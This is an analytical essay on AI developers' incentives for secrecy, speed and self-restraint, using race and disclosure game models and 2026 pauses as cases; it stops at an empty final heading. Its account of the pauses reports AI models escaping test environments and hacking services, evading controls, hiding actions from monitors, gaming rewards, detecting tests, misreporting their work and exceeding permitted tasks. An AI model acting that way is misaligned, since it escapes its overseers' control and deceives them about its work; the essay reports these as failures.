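# Why AI developers and states that profit from secrecy or speed might accept self-restraint

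## Who gains from secrecy and speed, and what self-restraint means

A frontier developer ("developer" for short) is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are only a handful, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments buy the models and regulate the companies, and some want powerful AI for their armed forces. Since 2023, officials, researchers and some of the companies' executives have asked developers to restrain themselves, for instance by publishing more about their models or training the next one more slowly. Many of these requests have no legal force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a large part of global AI policy depends on voluntary steps by major companies.

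Whether a developer agrees to such a request depends a good deal on how much secrecy or speed it would lose. Secrecy and speed benefit it in different ways, and most forms of restraint limit one far more than the other. Writers on AI policy often treat them as one interest. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the global politics of AI, traces opacity (outsiders' inability to see an actor's capabilities, methods, risks or conduct) to incentives that "prioritize speed, scalability, and competitive advantage over interpretability". The two are connected, since a company in a hurry documents less and a company with a lead has more to hide.

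### What secrecy protects

The respectable reason for secrecy is to protect methods. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train a model loses its advantage once rivals copy it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) observes that companies guard information about their models, data and infrastructure to keep their market position, though it also criticises the industry for treating far too much of its data as confidential. The legal defence of trade secrets is similar. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the case against forcing companies to disclose rests on the claim that secrecy promotes innovation by preventing free-riders from profiting from other people's work.

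Theft is another worry. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors about hostile states, insiders with access to its systems, and spies who might take a job there under a false identity. Secrecy that guards against theft plausibly serves the public too, since a thief has no reason to keep the developer's safeguards.

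Developers also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. It hides weaknesses and delays scrutiny, since no customer or regulator can object to a bad test result that the developer never published. Public agencies have no competitors, but *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* finds that they still invoke trade secrecy, partly because their vendors' contracts contain confidentiality terms, but occasionally to shield tools they built themselves from oversight.

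Outsiders can't easily tell good reasons for secrecy from bad ones. Wang and colleagues concede that a company may not disclose how it protects its weights because the details would help an attacker. They are less forgiving of silence about topics such as research into how AI could help with society's greatest challenges, which is hard to justify on security grounds.

### What speed wins

Speed here means having more capable models before rivals do, and its most direct reward is customers. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic wrote in its draft share prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Anthropic added that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

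Investors fund AI developers because they expect further progress. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. On his reading of the filing, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it claims it will lose to rivals if it fails at this.

The effect of speed on recruitment is less clear. Able researchers presumably like to work on the strongest models, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of his recruits came because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals grew more interested in a practice once candidates told them this was why. Amodei is an interested party, but if his account is even partly right, moving faster does not always help a developer recruit.

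States stand to gain a military advantage. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a country with sole access to AI that outperformed people at most cognitive tasks might use it to design new weapons, launch devastating cyber-attacks and run influence operations abroad. They call these capabilities speculative and doubt that such a lead would necessarily be decisive. But fear of a rival gaining that lead may be enough to make governments hurry.

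The case for speed also rests partly on the public good. Amodei, in an essay that argues for slowing down, opposes a full stop because he expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and because he believes authoritarian states must not be the first to develop powerful AI. Anyone who accepts those premises will think a month's delay harms patients and allies as well as shareholders.

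Two invented examples show that an AI developer can depend on speed while needing little secrecy, or the reverse. The first is a company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. It publishes a new model and a technical paper every three months because its business depends on other firms building on its latest work. It may keep its training data private, but it has few other secrets, so publishing its safety tests would do it almost no harm, while a three-month delay would mean losing a whole release. The second is a military programme that builds a model to read satellite images. Its budget, staff and methods are all classified, and the work takes eight years because testers must approve every component. The officers in charge could accept another year's delay but would never admit a foreign inspector.

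### Four kinds of self-restraint

Self-restraint means limiting one's own conduct when no law requires it. People ask AI developers to restrain themselves in four ways: disclosing information, giving outsiders access, withholding or limiting a release, and slowing development.

How much a developer loses by giving up secrecy depends on who already knows the information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that a developer loses little or nothing by publishing what its competitors have already found out. It also says that the industry is "not at the Pareto frontier", meaning that it could be more transparent in some respects without giving up anything else it values. Disclosure slows developers mostly by taking up staff time to write reports, although opponents of reporting duties argue that these duties slow innovation.

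Admitting outsiders also reduces secrecy, but it gives a few people detailed knowledge, whereas publication gives everyone a little. In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every developer take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to its internal systems, records or staff. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He cites as a precedent the bank supervisors who work among a bank's employees. Rivals learn nothing as long as the evaluators are discreet. The developer gives up control over who knows its weaknesses and when, but it loses speed only if work has to wait for the evaluators' verdict.

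A developer that withholds or limits a release gives up speed, and with it customers and revenue. This does not reduce secrecy and may increase it, since outsiders cannot test a model they cannot use. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote, in a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A developer can also release a model but restrict its uses, which lost Anthropic government business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of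 War designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it is still contesting in court.

Delaying training slows a developer more than withholding a finished model does. Engineers can use a withheld model to write code and build its successor, but a developer that starts training later has no new model to use in the meantime and risks losing its lead. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

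A slowdown is also hard to verify. Outsiders never saw the original start date, so they can't tell that it moved, as Tech Trenches, a sceptical personal blog, points out. To prove that it has slowed down, a developer must open its records or let someone in. A secretive developer may therefore resist a delay it could easily tolerate, because proving the delay would harm it more than the delay itself.

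### Promises and changing incentives

A developer can practise self-restraint without telling anyone. A public promise of restraint that no law requires is a voluntary commitment. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight such commitments to the White House, ranging from testing models for dangerous abilities to protecting their weights. Several developers signed another set in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026. The obvious weakness of voluntary measures, as Wang and colleagues note, is that they carry no penalty for non-compliance. A company may sign and do nothing, do only half of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody can check.

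A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes or because breaking it will be impossible. Patell and Guest, like *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), use a slightly looser definition, in which a commitment is credible when other actors believe it. But people often believe promises they shouldn't, and Patell and Guest add in a note that game theorists also require that it be rational for the promiser to follow through when the time comes.

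That moment may come long after the promise, and incentives change in between. In an invented example, a developer promises to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test until it has fixed the fault, which takes three months. When it signs, its nearest rival is nine months behind. It would keep its word at that point, because doing so would cost $50 million in lost sales, while breaking the promise would cost $200 million in lost trust. Eighteen months later the rival has caught up, and customers would switch during a three-month wait. Keeping the promise would now cost $600 million, and breaking it would still cost $200 million. A purely self-interested management would now break the promise, even though the developer made it in good faith.

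*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that competition puts steady pressure on companies to weaken their safety commitments, because rivals can undercut those that spend on safety. It also notes that companies revise these commitments unilaterally.

Patell and Guest write about states and use "restraint" more narrowly, to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the means. They describe two further problems with promising such restraint. The promiser may grow so strong that penalties that once looked heavy become trivial, which they call the "power shift" problem. The promiser's aims may also change, because new people take over or the old ones come to want different things, which they call the "type shift" problem.

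Both seem to carry over to companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes Anthropic as under pressure to keep its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations after its stock-market debut in November 2026. Its structure partly protects those values. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit, a trust of financially disinterested people elects most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements make it harder for new shareholders to change the company's aims, but they do much less to stop the founders from changing them.

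Promises of self-restraint can be made more reliable by increasing the penalty for breaking them or by making them impossible to break. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to do the latter, using devices attached to AI chips. An owner could bind the chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, without being able to undo it, and prove to others that the rules were in place. Each party could bind itself on condition that the other did the same, and could renew early, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. However, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cautions that the ability to make unbreakable commitments also helps with extortion and brinkmanship, and that a mistaken commitment could not be reversed.

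Verification means that someone other than the promiser checks whether the promiser is keeping a commitment. Reciprocity means that each side restrains itself only while the other does, so a side that keeps its promise loses less ground to its rival. Reputational cost is the trust a promiser loses when others learn that it broke its word, along with the business and goodwill that depend on that trust.

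### Three hard cases

A developer exercises self-restraint when it holds back from something it could do. If a chip shortage delays its next model by four months, the delay may do as much for safety as a deliberate pause, but self-restraint begins only if the developer keeps waiting once the chips arrive and it could start. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic listed an interruption of chip supplies from Taiwan among its business risks. A developer facing such a shortage could announce a safety pause, and outsiders would see the same delay either way. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi remarks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

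A developer may also pledge to do something it had already planned. Such a pledge is a voluntary commitment, but it adds no restraint when signed. The planned conduct may still be self-restraint. A company that already runs expensive safety tests, and delays releases when a model fails them, restrains itself with or without a pledge, but a company that promises not to sell a product it never meant to build gives up nothing. The pledge becomes a limit if the developer later wants to skip the tests but runs them because it gave its word. Outsiders can rarely tell these cases apart, so Wang and colleagues want companies to report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether they acted differently because of it.

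Finally, a developer might sign a pledge because a legislature is about to pass a stricter law. This counts as self-restraint, because the bill is not yet law and the developer could refuse to sign and risk the law passing. The threat doesn't disqualify the pledge, since every developer acts under some pressure from customers, staff or investors, and a definition that required pure motives would leave almost nothing to study. The case is closer to compulsion if an official already has the power to impose the same terms immediately. The self-restraint ends when the law takes effect, because the same conduct is then compliance. The companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023, for example, said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. If the legislature drops the bill instead, the pledge remains in place, but breaking it then risks only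 the developer's reputation.

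## When slowing down pays for a developer in a race

A developer can have reason to slow down even if it has made no promises and faces no threat of legislation. Haste makes accidents more likely, and an accident may hurt the developer more than a lead would help it. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends partly on what the rival is doing, as a small game with invented numbers illustrates.

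### A game with two developers

Two developers each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 50. If only one is fast, it earns 80 and the careful one earns 20. If both are fast, neither gets ahead, so each earns 50. Speed can also cause an accident, in which case each developer loses L, whoever caused it. The probability of an accident is 0 if both are careful, 0.10 if one is fast and 0.15 if both are.

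If the rival is careful, a careful developer earns 50 and a fast one expects 80 − 0.10L, where L is the loss from an accident. Speed adds 30 in earnings and 0.10L in expected losses, so going fast is better as long as L is below 300. If the rival is fast, a careful developer expects 20 − 0.10L and a fast one expects 50 − 0.15L. Speed still adds 30 but raises the probability of an accident by only 0.05, so going fast is better until L reaches 600. The threshold is higher because a developer with a fast rival already faces most of the risk, and its own caution removes only a third of it.

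Below 300, fast is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. These are the expected payoffs when L is 100, with the row developer's payoff first:

| L = 100 | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **Fast** | 70, 10 | 35, 35 |

Both developers go fast and expect 35 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that slows down alone can expect 10 instead of 35.

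The picture changes when L is 400:

| L = 400 | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50, 50 | −20, 40 |
| **Fast** | 40, −20 | −10, −10 |

Each developer now does best by matching the other. Being careful gives it 50 rather than 40 if the rival is careful, and being fast gives it −10 rather than −20 if the rival is fast. This is an assurance game, in which neither developer wants a race but each will race if it expects the other to. Being careful is the better choice if the developer puts the chance that its rival will be careful above 600/L − 1. That threshold is 50% when L is 400 and 20% when L is 500. When L is between 300 and 600, good evidence about a rival's plans can change what a developer does. Above 600, being careful is always better, so the evidence no longer matters.

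Much of the disagreement about racing is over which of these tables is closer to the truth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't in the racer's own interest. It rejects the prisoner's dilemma, which it attributes to people who favour racing, and argues that they underestimate the risks, may overestimate the prize, and forget that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In the game, this means that L is larger than they think and the 30 may be smaller.

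*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage and all players share the disaster. Players in this model deploy early however large the disaster is. The invented game gives a similar result after one change. If a second fast developer added nothing to the risk, so that the probability stayed at 0.10, a developer with a fast rival would gain 30 from moving fast and lose nothing, whatever the value of L. The risk of an accident gives a developer reason to slow down only to the extent that slowing down makes the accident less likely.

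### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of such a race, examines what happens when developers learn how strong their rivals are. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

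A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain from the cut is s × e × d/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds d to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of d/n. The team stops cutting safety when this loss equals the gain, at s = μ/(en).

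When every team knows everything, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team could win by setting its own just below s − Δ. That is worth doing only if s is above Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the leader lowers its safety to exactly Δ/e and wins. With full enmity (e = 1), the leader is only 30% safe if the gap is 0.3, and takes no risk if the gap is 1.

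The table gives all three equilibria (safety never exceeds 1) and applies them to two invented cases with two teams each.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster, e = 1, μ = 2 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 42% | 67% |

In both cases, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor that of others, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds generally. It's less clear whether teams that know their own strength should also learn that of others, since this increases the danger in the first case but reduces it in the second, where enmity and μ are both low. Risk also falls as enmity falls and as skill comes to matter more, and it usually rises with the number of teams.

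The model's apparent argument for secrecy applies only to knowledge of capabilities, not to publishing safety tests or accidents. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement. Developers that publish benchmark scores with every release are far from totally ignorant of each other's capabilities, so the practical choice is usually between the lower two rows.

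In a later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They found that revealing capabilities lowers the risk if rivals learn that they are far apart, because they then compete less, but raises it if they learn that they are close, because they then have more reason to cut corners. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. The leading AI companies know that they are close, which in this model gives them more reason to cut corners.

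These models also differ in who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and points out that the model gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster and so assumes that all suffer equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the risk falls only on players that ignored safety, while careful players give up some payoff and move more slowly.

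### The pauses of 2026

In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), hacked four unnamed services and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber-attack abilities in its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

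OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that date, but smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

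OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three weeks later, reports that reinforcement learning fell sharply after the shutdown of 20 July. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, however, the total across the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The August figures cover one week and OpenAI compiled them itself, but it had little reason to invent a result that makes its restraint look smaller. Researchers may have learned less from the weaker models than from Astra. Even so, pausing one model need not reduce the amount of training a developer does.

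Anthropic's restraint that summer was narrower. On 30 July the company reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside tester mistakenly left an evaluation connected to the internet. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outsiders' cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some environments were still awaiting a manual review or better monitoring software.

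Anthropic also kept releasing models. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentary, supposes that Anthropic had finished training its newly released Fable 5.1 much earlier, and sees no reason for the company to have held it back unless new problems turned up. It adds that neither company came close to the broad, long halt that pause campaigners want.

It was hard to tell at the time what Anthropic was doing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said the safeguards in its 186-page risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Judging by its later account, Anthropic had probably suspended some of those models' training environments by then. The two statements are compatible, because a developer can suspend some of a model's training tasks and continue the rest, but the August statement alone would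 not have led readers to expect a suspension.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model in training got around the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software issued an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most powerful models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the halt lasted 11 days. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws.

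OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, but its announcement came only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that assess AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

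On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot, and OpenAI shelved it for a different reason. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

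Cancelling the model delayed OpenAI's product line only briefly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the launch of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That was two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have appeared. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) notes that Astra was the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of further AI. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and filters in response.

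Anthropic's later delay, from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, applies to pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

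### Accidents, regulators or headlines

The timing and scope of the summer pauses are consistent with a fear of accidents. Both developers stopped after real break-ins, and they stopped the work most likely to cause another. Anthropic had also acted before it had any incident to answer for. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures are the best available evidence of a motive other than publicity. But they also protected the company's secrets and probably improved its products, and Anthropic's account of them dates from 31 August, when it had a strong reason to show that it had been careful all along.

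Both companies also had to consider government officials. Axios mentions a voluntary federal review that each had to get through. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* relays a report on GPT-6.1 Astra in which an OpenAI spokesperson promised to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry and "not only for one company". The promise suggests that OpenAI had regulators in mind, but it doesn't prove that they caused the decision.

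Publicity is just as plausible a motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. She described them as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Their staff were also an audience. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

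The shelved release also has a commercial explanation, since a company might withhold a model that acts without permission and misreports its work simply because it is a poor product. But the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding work unaided, and OpenAI shelved it a day before a developer conference where it had often presented new products. So OpenAI probably lost something by withholding it.

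The public record can't fully separate these motives, mainly because the July break-ins triggered them all at once. The break-ins showed that the models were dangerous, drew officials' attention and made headlines, so each explanation predicts a pause at about the same time. The direct damage also fell largely on other companies. Such an accident affects a self-interested developer mostly through how regulators, customers and staff respond, so fear of accidents and fear of regulators overlap. In the two-developer game, all of these motives are included in L.

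Most of what outsiders know about the decisions also comes from the developers, who would rather cite safety than share prices. Executives in one company may have agreed on a pause for different reasons. The motives for Anthropic's November delay are a little easier to narrow down. Amodei says that no incident prompted it, and he announced it eleven days after the company's shares began trading, so the announcement can't have helped to sell them. He may still have meant it to impress legislators, whom he asked for regulation in the same essay.

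A developer's motive for pausing helps predict whether it will pause again. If it fears accidents, it should pause after a near miss even when nobody outside has heard of it, but if it fears bad publicity, it would probably carry on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

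### Handing over the lead

The usual objection to slowing down is that a careful leader merely gives up the lead to someone else. Some versions of this objection are self-serving, but it is a serious concern. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions count, so a leader that takes great care and loses has not directly protected anyone.

Their model also shows when the objection holds. For example, two teams might have full enmity and a gap of 0.3, with the leader 30% safe. If the leader publicly commits to 50%, the second team can win at just under 20%, which leaves the world worse off than before. If the leader commits to 100%, the second team can win at just under 70%. The leader still loses the race, but the winner is more than twice as safe as the leader would have been. This assumes that the second team cuts no more corners than it has to, which may be optimistic.

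A developer with a large enough lead can be careful and still win. In the two-developer game, speed is worth 30 to each side. If a leader were so far ahead that speed was worth only 5 to it, caution would be its best choice against a careful rival once L passed 50, and against any rival once L passed 100. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, reaches a compatible result for the state that is behind. If that state is not very capable, or the two states are only moderately hostile, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

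Actual leads are small. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days used up even less time, and the August one set it back less because Anthropic was suspending some of its own training at about the same time. These cases suggest that a pause of a few weeks rarely decides a race unless the rivals are almost level, but they don't show that a developer could stop for a year and stay competitive.

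The objection also depends on who bears the loss from an accident. So far both developers have lost L, whoever was at fault. Suppose instead that only fast developers bear the loss. A careful developer with a fast rival then earns 20 whether or not there is an accident, compared with 50 − 0.15L if it speeds up too, so it prefers caution once L passes 200. With a careful rival, the threshold stays at 300. Caution is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does once L passes 300, rather than 600 as before.

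Developers have an incentive to race if outsiders bear most of the damage from an accident. The risk of an accident that does 800 worth of harm for each developer in the race would make both careful if they bore all the harm themselves. If the public absorbs three-quarters of it, each developer's own loss, L, is only 200, and both are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

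## When a secretive developer gains by disclosing

Customers, investors and officials may assume the worst about a model's safety if its developer publishes nothing. When they do, a developer with good results loses by withholding them. The risk of an accident can also persuade a developer to slow down, but it gives the developer little reason to make its records public.

### Why silence can look like bad news

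Economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out this argument in 1981, and *The Kind of Silence* (2022) traces it back to a paper that Grossman wrote with Oliver Hart a year earlier. Economists call the result unravelling. It assumes that disclosing in itself brings the developer no expense or harm, that the developer can prove any true claim and can't get away with a false one, that outsiders know the developer has the information, and that they reward better results, for instance by paying more.

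In a hypothetical example, safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own figure. Outsiders value a developer at the quality they expect it to have, so if nobody publishes, they value everyone at the average, 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing, and one at 80 would gain 30. Once these developers have published, outsiders know that the silent ones are between 0 and 50, and value them at 25. Those above 25 then gain by publishing, and outsiders value the rest at 12.5. This continues until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain, so even developers with mediocre results publish them, because silence would make them look worse.

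The process stops early if publishing has a cost, say 20. If every developer worth more than t publishes, outsiders value the silent ones at t/2. A developer worth exactly t gets t − 20 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when t = 40. Developers above 40 therefore publish, and outsiders value the rest at 20. A developer at 35 is worth 15 more than outsiders think, but proving it would cost 20, so it stays silent.

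| Cost of publishing | Who publishes | Outsiders' value for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone above 0 | 0 |
| 20 | Everyone above 40 | 20 |
| 40 | Everyone above 80 | 40 |
| 50 | Nobody | 50 |

If publishing costs 50, even a flawless developer is left with only 50, the same as it would have by staying silent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this version of the argument to two papers from the early 1980s, one by Jovanovic and one by Verrecchia. As the cost rises, outsiders can infer less from silence, because more good developers stay silent too.

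### How well AI developers fit the argument

Writing a disclosure takes few resources. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five such summaries, mostly from the open-source community. Four met the law's standard, so small teams can evidently write one. Yet in March 2026, five months before penalties were due to begin, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

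Large developers worry about how rivals and lawyers would use the information they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies each year on how much they publish about their main AI models, suggests that copyright lawsuits deter companies from describing their training data. It adds that companies may regard their computing power as a competitive advantage, and that publishing a model's risks could help injured customers sue. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that xAI challenged a California law on training-data disclosure in court, arguing that it would effectively destroy the value of the company's training pipeline. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all complied with that law by the deadline, in varying detail, so at least a disclosure with little detail can't be ruinous.

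Even developers that give their models away guard their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Regular disclosure can also lower a firm's value over time. In the model in *The Kind of Silence*, a firm that is habitually candid has to publish bad news more often, and its value may fall further than if it had kept saying little.

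Unravelling also requires that a developer can prove any true claim, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out. If outsiders could check nothing, a developer at 10 could claim to be at 90, so outsiders would ignore every claim and value every developer at 50. In practice, outsiders can check some of what AI developers claim. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others repeat the tests. None reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, and a model that has already seen the questions may score better than it should. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), developers released many notable models in 2025 through interfaces that limit what users can do with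 them, and they rarely shared the training code, which makes independent testing harder.

A developer that hides nothing may still be unable to prove some safety claims. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve this. A developer with a safe model would then struggle to distinguish itself from one whose model only behaves well when tested. This weakens the argument for disclosure, but disclosure could still expose failures that a model doesn't hide.

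Outsiders also often don't know which tests a developer has run. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. The other nine may have run no tests or may have kept the results private. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this kind of doubt can let those with bad results stay silent. Suppose, in the invented example, that publishing is free again but only half of the developers have measured their safety. The other half, who average 50, have nothing to publish. Their presence raises outsiders' estimate of every silent developer, so unravelling stops at about 41. Developers that know they are below 41 stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish them from those that never measured their safety. If 90% of developers had measured it, the cut-off would fall to 24. Requiring every developer to run certain tests would therefore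 put pressure on silent ones to publish, even if publication remained voluntary.

Finally, many customers don't choose a model by its safety. If only half of customers did, publishing would bring in half as much, and a cost of 20 would deter as many developers as a cost of 40 does in the table. If 40% or fewer did, no developer would publish. The index provides some evidence that disclosure depends on what customers want, since the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses that build on a model take on its risks and so want to know about its data and safeguards, while consumers can do less with such details. However, four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39 out of 100.

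### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

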